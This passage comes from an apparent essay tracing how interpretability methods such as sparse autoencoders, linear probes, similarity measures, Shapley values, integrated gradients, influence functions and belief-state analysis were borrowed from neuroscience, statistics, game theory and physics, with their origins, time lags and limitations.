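Gao and colleagues also had to invent ways of judging the result. A common measure compares the autoencoder with deleting the activations altogether, and by that measure their largest one preserved 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance. But deleting the activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. They therefore asked how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did when it ran on the reconstructed activations. It would take only 10 percent of what GPT-4 had used, which meant the autoencoder was missing a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned.

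### The negative results of 2025

Doubts about the features themselves grew in 2025, when *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that common quality scores were similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that language researchers had met this problem before, when some early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, until researchers designed better controls.

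In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders and made them a lower priority. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples. A plain linear probe, which takes one weighted sum of all the activations, did almost perfectly. A probe restricted to a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

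This was a fair test of whether the features were the natural units of the model's computation. If the model had a feature for harmful intent and the autoencoder had found it, one feature should have been enough. It was a less fair test of the method's usefulness, because the probe had labeled examples of what to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that sparse autoencoders are poor tools for acting on known concepts but good ones for discovering unknown concepts. The base64 feature supports their argument, since nobody would have thought to train a probe for it. Anthropic's researchers also continued the work, and in the same month as DeepMind's announcement they used a related kind of sparse dictionary to trace how one of the company's commercial models arrived at its answers.

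Sharkey, who had done as much as anyone to introduce the method, wrote in June 2025 that the research program built on it had entered a crisis. He had earlier worried that the features were too fine-grained, that they might not be the ones the network uses, and that a list of features does not explain how they interact. He proposed breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. Adam Shai replied that this sounded like much the same approach applied to a different object.

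Sparse autoencoders remained a standard tool in 2026. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers them at length, and Tan and colleagues built SAEScientist-Bench to test how well AI agents do research with them. But the hope that one dictionary would list everything a model represents has faded.

A borrowed method can count as an advance even if its later results disappoint. Sparse autoencoders count because they let researchers find features they had not thought of, and many groups independently adopted them. If later results could remove them, the total would depend on the year of the count. To be fair, the same test would also have to apply to methods invented within interpretability, some of which have disappointed too. Under this rule, the count measures how often borrowed ideas catch on, not how often they solve the problem that prompted the borrowing.

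## Linear probes and measures of representational similarity

The linear probe, which outperformed sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's 2025 test, is one of the field's older tools. It closely resembles a method that neuroscientists had used on brain scans since 2001. Measures for comparing two networks also have a counterpart in brain imaging, but the two kinds of tool reached interpretability in different ways.

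A researcher might use a linear probe to find out whether a layer encodes the tense of a sentence. The first step is to run thousands of labeled sentences through the network and save the layer's activation vector h for each. The researcher then trains the probe, a simple classifier, on these vectors while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W and b are the probe's weights and biases, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities, one for each tense. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer holds information about tense in a form that a weighted sum can extract. (The logit lens, a later method, is in effect a probe that needs no training, because it uses the model's own unembedding.)

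Because a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of neuron activations, there are some properties it cannot detect. For example, if two neurons are each either on or off, no weighted sum with a cutoff can detect whether exactly one of them is on. A probe with a hidden layer can, but it does part of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the network.

### Decoding brain scans

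In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled images while scanning their brains with functional MRI, which measures blood flow, a proxy for neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers had usually looked for individual voxels that responded strongly to one category. Haxby's group compared whole patterns across the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. They split each person's data in half and found that the pattern for shoes in one half matched the shoe pattern in the other half better than it matched the patterns for other categories. According to *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*, a description of analysis software, a category had a distinct pattern even in areas that responded most to another category.

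*Beyond mind-reading* (Norman, Polyn and colleagues, 2006), a review that Haxby co-wrote, called this approach multi-voxel pattern analysis and divided it into four steps, each of which has a counterpart in probing.

| Step | Brain scans | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Choose which voxels to include | Choose a layer |
| Pattern assembly | Label each pattern of voxel activity with what the person was viewing | Label each activation vector with a property of the input |
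| Classifier training | Train a classifier on some of the patterns | Train a probe on some of the vectors |
| Generalization testing | Test it on new patterns | Test it on new vectors |

Most of the studies in the review used linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of voxel activities, as a linear probe does with neuron activities. The main practical difference is the data. According to *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, Haxby's public dataset has 96 patterns for each of six people, one for each of eight categories in each of 12 runs. A network can supply millions of patterns without scanner noise.

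Norman and colleagues credited the classifiers to machine learning. In their view, the recent insight was that reading a brain scan is a pattern-recognition problem like reading handwriting, so existing techniques for handwriting would also work on brain scans. Neuroscientists had therefore borrowed the classifier from computer scientists, who already had it when they began to study their own networks.

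### The papers of 2016

*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea of probing a system's internal representations to neuroscience, and reports that several groups later introduced it to artificial networks. Neuroscience came first by this account, but the later groups may not have known of the earlier work. At least five groups published versions of the method in 2016, and their papers give different reasons for it.

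Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from information theory. They wanted to measure how much information each layer gains about the correct answer Y, and a standard theorem showed that it gains none. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so the uncertainty about Y can only stay the same or grow:

H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|h₁) ≤ H(Y|h₂) ≤ …

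Here X is the input, hₖ is the output of layer k, and H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. Yet the layers do something useful. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as raw code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. They therefore measured how suitable each layer's output is for a linear classifier, rather than how much information it contains, because the final layer of such a network is a linear classifier and the earlier layers prepare the data for it.

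Alain and Bengio used probes mainly to diagnose faults. In one experiment they built a 128-layer network to recognize handwritten digits, with a shortcut that carried the input directly to layer 64. The probes showed that the network did not use layers 1 to 63, even after long training. None of the 11 references in the first version of their paper is about the brain, but in a later version they said they had borrowed the diode symbol in their diagrams from electrical engineering.

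Researchers had several methods for turning a sentence into a vector, but could compare them only by how well they served some larger task. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* by training classifiers to recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from the vector alone. They cited no neuroscience, and their classifiers were not linear probes because they had a hidden layer. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) wanted to know whether a translation network learns the grammar of its source language as a by-product.

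The best evidence of borrowing is in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, by Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016). They tested whether a classifier could tell from a sentence's vector if "school" was acting or being acted upon. It was right 91 percent of the time with one kind of vector, and no better than chance with two kinds that average the word vectors. They wrote that their method "resembles" the decoding of brain activity in a 2015 study by Frankland and Greene, who looked for where the brain represents who did what to whom. But they also compared the method to earlier work on word vectors and to test suites for grammar software.

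Under the strict rule, probing is a convergent reinvention, because a noted resemblance is only grade-five evidence of borrowing. Under the lenient rule it is an import, because Ettinger had co-written a 2014 study of brain responses to speech, which is grade-two evidence. The strict classification describes the field as a whole better, because Alain and Bengio arrived at the same procedure from a theorem about entropy within about two months of Ettinger's group, and would probably have done so without any earlier work on decoding brain scans.

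The source lag is 15 years, from 2001 to 2016. The opportunity lag is four years, counted from the deep image networks of 2012. Belinkov and Durrani (2019) reported that the procedure had become common for analyzing language networks, so the uptake lag is about three years.

### Decodable does not mean used

Neuroscientists had learned that a successful classifier proves less than it seems to. One of their standard warnings, about "decoding from the retina", is that everything a person can see about an object is in principle decodable from the retina, even though the retina does not recognize objects. This reasoning rests on the same theorem that Alain and Bengio started from, and many neuroscientists, like Alain and Bengio, used only linear classifiers in response. Kamitani and Tong had argued against more powerful ones in 2005.

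The linear restriction doesn't show whether the brain uses the information. Norman and colleagues cautioned in 2006 that a region can carry information about something without playing a causal role in behavior. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* went further, arguing that the method doesn't reliably show what information the brain uses during a task or where that information is. Ritchie and others, in *Decoding the Brain*, later challenged the assumption that successful decoding is good evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents.

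Researchers studying neural networks faced the same problem, and Adi and colleagues met an early form of it. Their simplest sentence vector was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which doesn't depend on word order. Given that vector and two of the words, a classifier still identified which word came first 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. When they gave it only the two words, accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points, because the classifier had mostly learned which English words tend to come before others.

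The average also revealed sentence length, with an accuracy of 45 to 65 percent against a baseline of 20 percent. Adi and colleagues traced this to a statistical side effect of averaging. If word vectors point in random directions, the average of N of them has a length proportional to 1/√N, so the vector for a 20-word sentence is about half as long as the vector for a 5-word sentence.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a general check, the control task. A researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined

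selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy but also scores 93 percent on the control task, its selectivity is only 4 points, and the high score may reflect the probe's capacity to memorize. A control score of 70 percent would make the 97 percent much better evidence about the network. Neuroscientists also shuffle labels, but usually at random across trials, to measure the accuracy expected by chance. A control task keeps each word's label the same throughout, so the probe can memorize it.

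Control tasks address the power of the probe, but even a selective probe can find information that the network ignores. Researchers in the two fields showed this within a few years of each other. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which visual categories could be decoded from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorized what they saw. In 2021, Ravichander and others found that language models encode properties that their task doesn't require, and Elazar and others found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model depends on the information the probe finds.

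Norman and colleagues' warning was ten years old when the first probing papers came out, so wider reading could have saved time. It would not have supplied the remedy, because neuroscientists had not fully solved the problem either. Lindsay (2022) argued in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that there was little empirical evidence that the field's common analysis tools work, and proposed testing them on artificial networks.

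Neuroscientists routinely used encoders, which network researchers had largely not taken up. An encoder predicts activity from a property, whereas a probe is a decoder, which predicts the property from the activity. Ivanova and colleagues explained that both sounds and grammar might be decodable from a layer, but if sounds account for far more of the variation in its activity, the layer is closer to a processor of sounds.

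Probes remain in wide use. *LPASS* (2025), a project that uses them to find security flaws in code, lists other applications such as ranking documents, studying hallucinations and reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The right test of a probe depends on its purpose. For a monitor such as DeepMind's detector of harmful intent, it matters little whether the model uses the information, as long as the probe still works on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A researcher who wants to explain the model does need to know this, and has to intervene to find out. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the decoded information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that interventions still leave some doubt about where the model processes the information, since deleting grammatical information from an early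 layer can do damage even when the network processes grammar several layers later.

### Comparing two networks

Measures of representational similarity compare how two layers, or two whole networks, respond to the same inputs, so unlike probes they do not require a researcher to choose a property in advance. Matching the networks neuron by neuron works badly, because each may spread the same information over its neurons differently.

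Canonical correlation analysis, which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, avoids this problem. Hotelling wanted to relate two sets of measurements on the same people, such as schoolchildren's scores on reading tests and on arithmetic tests. For networks, let X and Y be tables of the two layers' activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The method looks for the weighted mixture of neurons in each layer that makes the two mixtures correlate most strongly:

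ρ₁ = max corr(Xu, Yv), over all weights u and v

Canonical correlation analysis finds the mixture of neurons in each network that gives the most correlated pair, then the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Suppose one network has two independent neurons, a₁ and a₂, with equal variance, and the other has b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ − a₂. No correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is stronger than 0.71, positive or negative. But a₁ is half of b₁ + b₂, and a₂ is half of b₁ − b₂, so both canonical correlations are 1.

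Maithra Raghu and colleagues brought the technique to deep networks in 2017 as SVCCA, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. They discarded directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary, which are mostly noise, then computed and averaged the canonical correlations. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end and found that the layers nearest the input settle first. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace similarity measures to the study of word vectors, but Raghu and colleagues named Hotelling's technique in their title, so SVCCA is an import on first-grade evidence. The source lag is 81 years and the opportunity lag is five.

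Canonical correlation works poorly on wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, some combination of neurons can fit almost anything, so the correlations approach 1 even if the networks have nothing in common. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed an alternative, centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar the inputs are to one another within each network, then compares those similarities between networks. They took the formula from statistical machine learning and noted that neuroscientists already had a name for the tables of similarities it compares.

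Measures of representational similarity take their name from representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. They wanted to compare brain scans, recordings from single cells and computer models, which have no units in common. They measured how differently a system responds to each pair of stimuli and arranged the results in a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. *The position of visual word forms in the anatomical and representational space*, for instance, fills such a table with the distances between brain patterns for faces, scenes, words and numbers. Two systems given the same stimuli yield tables of the same size, which a researcher can correlate.

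In the two-neuron example, every distance in the second network is √2 times the corresponding distance in the first, so the tables match perfectly. If b₂ were ten times as large, the canonical correlations would still be 1, but the tables would no longer match. The two methods therefore use different criteria for whether two representations are the same.

Neuroscientists themselves brought this method to neural networks. In 2014 Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 computer models with data from human and monkey visual cortex, and a deep image network matched the brain data most closely. They were trying to explain the brain, but this required analyzing the inside of the network. Later Kriegeskorte and others applied the method to networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found considerable differences in the later layers. This counts as an import on first-grade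 evidence, with a source lag of six years and an opportunity lag of two.

In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had already compared small artificial networks by correlating the distances between their activation patterns. Dating the idea from their paper would make it an invention of the field. But the researchers who applied it to deep networks in 2014 used representational similarity analysis, and they included the neuroscientist who had developed that method.

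## Shapley values and influence functions, from game theory and statistics

Attribution methods divide responsibility for a result among the things that produced it, such as an image's pixels, a network's neurons or its training examples. Game theorists and statisticians worked on this problem decades before deep networks existed, and the researchers who brought their methods into interpretability mostly credited them in the first papers.

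### Dividing a prize among three people

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the example of three men who answer quiz questions and together win one dollar for each question that the best of them gets right. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they win $5. The first man's score sets the prize, but without him the others would still win $4.

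Shapley's rule adds the men to the group one at a time and credits each with the amount he adds to the winnings. That amount depends on who is already in the group, so the rule averages it over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | First man adds | Second man adds | Third man adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
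| 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In symbols, if v(S) is what a group S would earn and P is the set of members who joined before member i, then

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two members who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares, and a member who never adds anything gets zero. If the group plays two games, each member's share of the combined winnings is the sum of his shares from each game.

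### From regression to neural networks

Researchers explain a model this way by treating its inputs as the players and its output as the prize. Statisticians began with regression, where they wanted to know how much each variable contributes to a model's fit. This is hard to determine when variables are correlated, because one can substitute for another. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) solved the problem with the Shapley value.

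The same calculation was already in the statistical literature. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traced it to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who averaged over all orders of the variables without much theoretical justification. Chevan and Sutherland published a more general version in 1991. According to Pintér, in *Regression games*, they did not realize it was the Shapley value until another statistician pointed this out a year later, and Lipovetsky and Conklin knew of neither paper.

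Existing methods in machine learning hid one input at a time and recorded how the prediction changed, which fails for an expression such as "1 OR 1". Hiding either input leaves the answer at 1, so neither seems to matter. In 2009 Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague proposed hiding every possible subset of inputs instead. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that a version of this method gives the Shapley value. In the "1 OR 1" example, the expected answer with both inputs hidden is 3/4, so the two inputs share the remaining 1/4 equally and get 1/8 each. Because 20 inputs have over a million subsets, they estimated the Shapley value by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

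They also cited an earlier use inside neural networks. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) treated the elements of a network as the players and calculated each element's contribution from how well the network performed with various combinations disabled. Two years later, in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, the same group analyzed networks of up to 100 elements that controlled simulated animals searching for food.

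Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, made the idea popular. They showed that six existing methods explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the inputs, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties they considered desirable. They also found a way to calculate the values by weighted linear regression, and discovered while writing the paper that econometricians had published an equivalent formula in 1988. One of their tests used a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits.

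| Target | Deliberate first use | Years after 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in a regression | Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001 | 48 |
| Elements of a small neural network | Keinan and colleagues, 2004 | 51 |
| Inputs behind one prediction of any classifier | Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010 | 57 |
| Inputs of a deep image network | Lundberg and Lee, 2017 | 64 |

The most suitable date for interpretability is 2017. One version of SHAP works backward through a deep network's layers, so it uses the network's internals even though it assigns credit to the inputs. Using 2017 gives a source lag of 64 years and an opportunity lag of five. In 2020, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou) described the Shapley value as widely adopted in interpretability, which makes the uptake lag about three years.

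SHAP is named after the Shapley value, which is first-grade evidence that interpretability borrowed the idea from game theory. But researchers had reached the same calculation at least twice, and probably three times, without starting from game theory, so interpretability researchers would probably have found it anyway. Game theory's main contribution was the proof that no other rule meets Shapley's conditions.

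### Integrated gradients

A simpler measure of an input's importance is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, but it can be badly misleading. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that an image classifier labeled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose to 0.997.

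The cause was saturation. Once the network has enough evidence for "camera", more of the same evidence barely changes the score, so the important pixels have tiny gradients. The remedy was to start from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and brighten it gradually into the real image x, measuring the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i along this path, and multiplying it by the pixel's total change gives the pixel's share of the change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the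 first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

The formula comes from *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), in which Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists later used it to divide the cost of a project among its users. The 2017 paper mentions the match with the Aumann–Shapley method only in a remark, but its conclusion says that the cost-sharing literature inspired the approach. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), by Sun and Sundararajan, had already applied the method to online advertising and investment portfolios.

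Integrated gradients therefore counts as an import, based on first-grade and second-grade evidence. It counts separately from SHAP because it has a different source. The source lag is 42 years, from 1974 to 2016, and the opportunity lag is four years. By 2020 several groups had extended the method from inputs to neurons, so uptake took at most four years.

The method was appealing partly because it was fast. It usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas adding the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one at a time, in a single order, takes 10,000 runs of the network. The method also exposed a bug in a network that predicts how molecules behave. Atoms with different neighbors were getting identical attributions, and Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in how the designers had connected the layers.

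### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley's theorem picks out one way to divide the prize, but only once someone has specified the game. Specifying the game for a model requires deciding what happens when an input is absent, since most networks can't run with a pixel missing.

Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally likely. We want to explain an output of 1. Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a set of inputs as the model's expected output given only those inputs. Knowing either input determines the output and raises the expectation from 0.5 to 1, so each input gets 0.25, even though the model ignores the second. Another definition fills in missing inputs at random, as if they were independent. The first input then gets 0.5 and the second gets nothing, but the calculation runs the model on mismatched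 pairs that never occur in the data. Both answers satisfy all four conditions. Lundberg and Lee chose the first definition, but their practical approximations assume independence, which leads to the second.

*The Explanation Game* criticizes SHAP for giving substantial credit to features that play no role in the model. Statisticians had already debated the same point. Grömping noted in 2007 that the regression version can give a share to a variable with a coefficient of zero, and defended this in some cases. A share of zero would be misleading if the variable affects the outcome by influencing the other variables, but correct if one of the others influences it instead. The regression alone can't distinguish the two situations. Lundberg and Lee's ten references do not include this debate about interpretation, so they appear to have borrowed the formula without it.

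The two methods that descend from Shapley can also disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Sun and Sundararajan had proved in 2011 that the two methods always agree only for a narrow class of functions, which excludes most neural networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) showed that several popular methods give exact Shapley values on linear models, though these models least need explaining. Critics also found fault with the 2017 proof that integrated gradients is the unique method of its kind, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated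 Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offered other grounds for singling it out.

Even an undisputed attribution gives little information about how a model works. In another of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, but 2 if the patient has both. For a patient with both, each symptom gets a Shapley value of 1. Those values don't show that either symptom alone would have produced a higher score.

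The case for the methods is stronger when researchers test an attribution by intervening. Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 filters (groups of neurons that apply the same pattern across an image) in the classifier Inception-v3. Disabling the top 10, by fixing each filter's output at its average, cut accuracy from 74 to 38 percent. Disabling the top 20 cut it to 8 percent, while disabling 20 random filters made no difference. The ranking therefore found filters the network depends on, whether or not the exact shares mean anything. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extended the approach by adapting the 2004 method of Keinan's group to deep networks with many outputs.

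### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel used the idea to study how far a single bad measurement can distort an estimate, and around 1980 Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed it for regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to deep networks to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction. Removing each example in turn and retraining the network would be more direct, but it would take far too long.

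Let θ be the model's parameters after training and L(z, θ) its loss on example z. If we add a small extra weight ε to z, the parameters shift at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest, so the minus sign means that extra weight pulls the parameters toward fitting z better. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over all the data curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and one example can't move them far. The effect on the loss for a test case t is then

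influence of z on t = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing an example from a set of n corresponds to ε = −1/n. Suppose we fit a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(z − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient is −6 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift the mean by −6/4, to 2.5. The actual mean of the remaining numbers is 2. The formula is a linear approximation, and it becomes more accurate as n grows and each example matters less.

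The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is hard to compute for a large network. One of Cook and Weisberg's examples had 24 data points and 10 parameters, so an exact solution was easy, but a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang never wrote out either matrix, because the formula requires only the product of H⁻¹ and one vector. A 1994 algorithm multiplies the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient. A technique from 2016 builds up the product with H⁻¹ from many such multiplications, each using a randomly chosen training example.

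*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have a million entries each, while the part they replace has a trillion. The paper was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters.

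Influence functions are an import on first-grade evidence, because Koh and Liang presented them as a classic technique from robust statistics. The source lag is 43 years, counting from Hampel, and the opportunity lag is five. Uptake is harder to date, but by 2020 other groups were extending the method and applying it to text models, as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020).

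### How far to trust an influence estimate

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks don't meet this assumption because their loss has many valleys and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of one. Koh and Liang added a damping term to H to keep the calculation stable, then compared their estimates with actual retraining. On a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86.

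They also showed that the estimates could guide an attack on a large image classifier in which only the top layer was retrained. For 57 percent of the test images that the model had classified correctly, they could make it misclassify the image by changing one of the 1,800 training images too slightly to see.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019), Basu, You and Feizi pointed out that the straight-line approximation can be poor when researchers remove a whole group of examples, and proposed a correction. In 2020, Basu and others reported that influence estimates for single examples were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deeper ones.

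In reply, Juhan Bae and others argued in 2022 that influence functions in deep networks estimate how the trained network would change if it adjusted its fit to one example while staying close to its current weights and predictions. This differs from the effect of retraining without the example. Grosse and colleagues validated their estimates against the quantity Bae and others described. On this account the calculation remains meaningful, but a high influence score no longer implies that a model trained without the example would behave differently.

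Grosse and colleagues also cautioned that they studied models that had only been pretrained, so their results concern how a model learned to produce a response, not why the finished assistant gave it. The models were smaller than the one behind the assistant, and influence patterns varied so much with size that the researchers were unsure how far their findings applied to it.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) addresses the first limitation by extending the method to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Its comparison of EK-FAC with other methods used a model with only about 1.6 million parameters. EK-FAC had the best balance of accuracy and efficiency, with an accuracy score of 0.61. Ignoring the attention heads made each estimate about a quarter faster but lowered the score to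 0.52.

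## Theories brought in from physics, statistics and neuroscience since 2023

Since 2023, interpretability researchers have borrowed whole theories, with their own vocabulary and predictions. They took computational mechanics from physics, singular learning theory from statistics and global workspace theory from neuroscience. Shapley values and influence functions, by contrast, were each borrowed as a single formula.

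### Computational mechanics and belief states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young laid the foundations of computational mechanics in 1989 to study how predictable chaotic systems are. The theory describes what an observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Suppose a hidden process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. After a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that it was the fixed 1 and a 1/3 chance that it was the random digit. A second 1 in a row must be the random digit, so the observer then knows the position for certain. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state η, and each new token x changes it by Bayes' rule:

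η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the process emits x while moving from one hidden state to another. Two different belief states can give the same forecast for the next token. For example, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both before the observer has seen anything and after "10", but after "10" the observer knows that the random digit can't come next.

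Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, reasoned that a transformer trained on sequences from a process with hidden states should also hold belief states. They tested this with Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new token maps the whole triangle into part of itself, and repeating this produces a fractal, which the researchers could compute without looking at a network.

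They trained a small transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64-dimensional residual stream on every possible input. Linear regression then found the plane that best matched the predicted beliefs, and the activations projected onto it formed the fractal. The pattern developed gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the pattern.

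A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one. This information was spread over several layers and had partly disappeared by the last.

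The theory specifies what information a good predictor needs, but it doesn't require that information to lie in a plane that regression can find. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without this layout, so the linear layout was a discovery about trained networks. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

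#### From toy processes to language models

Exact belief updating goes one token at a time, whereas attention handles all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer approximates exact updating despite this difference. Attention adds a correction to the starting belief for each earlier token, and the correction shrinks by a constant factor for every step back (0.55 in one example). The resulting sums form a different fractal from the exact beliefs. The researchers also derived this fractal from the theory, and the MLP turns it into approximately the exact one. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) also reports belief states in three kinds of recurrent network.

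An observer of five independent processes running at once, each with three states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of states but only 10 to track each process separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers ended up using about 10. Even when the processes were not quite independent, the networks began with the lower-dimensional arrangement and added dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that exchange information.

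In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this work to six open language models not trained on such data. They prompted each model with 20,000-token strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with another, the model's predictions shifted to match. Part of that effect may come from the next-token forecast, which is a component of the belief state. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well.

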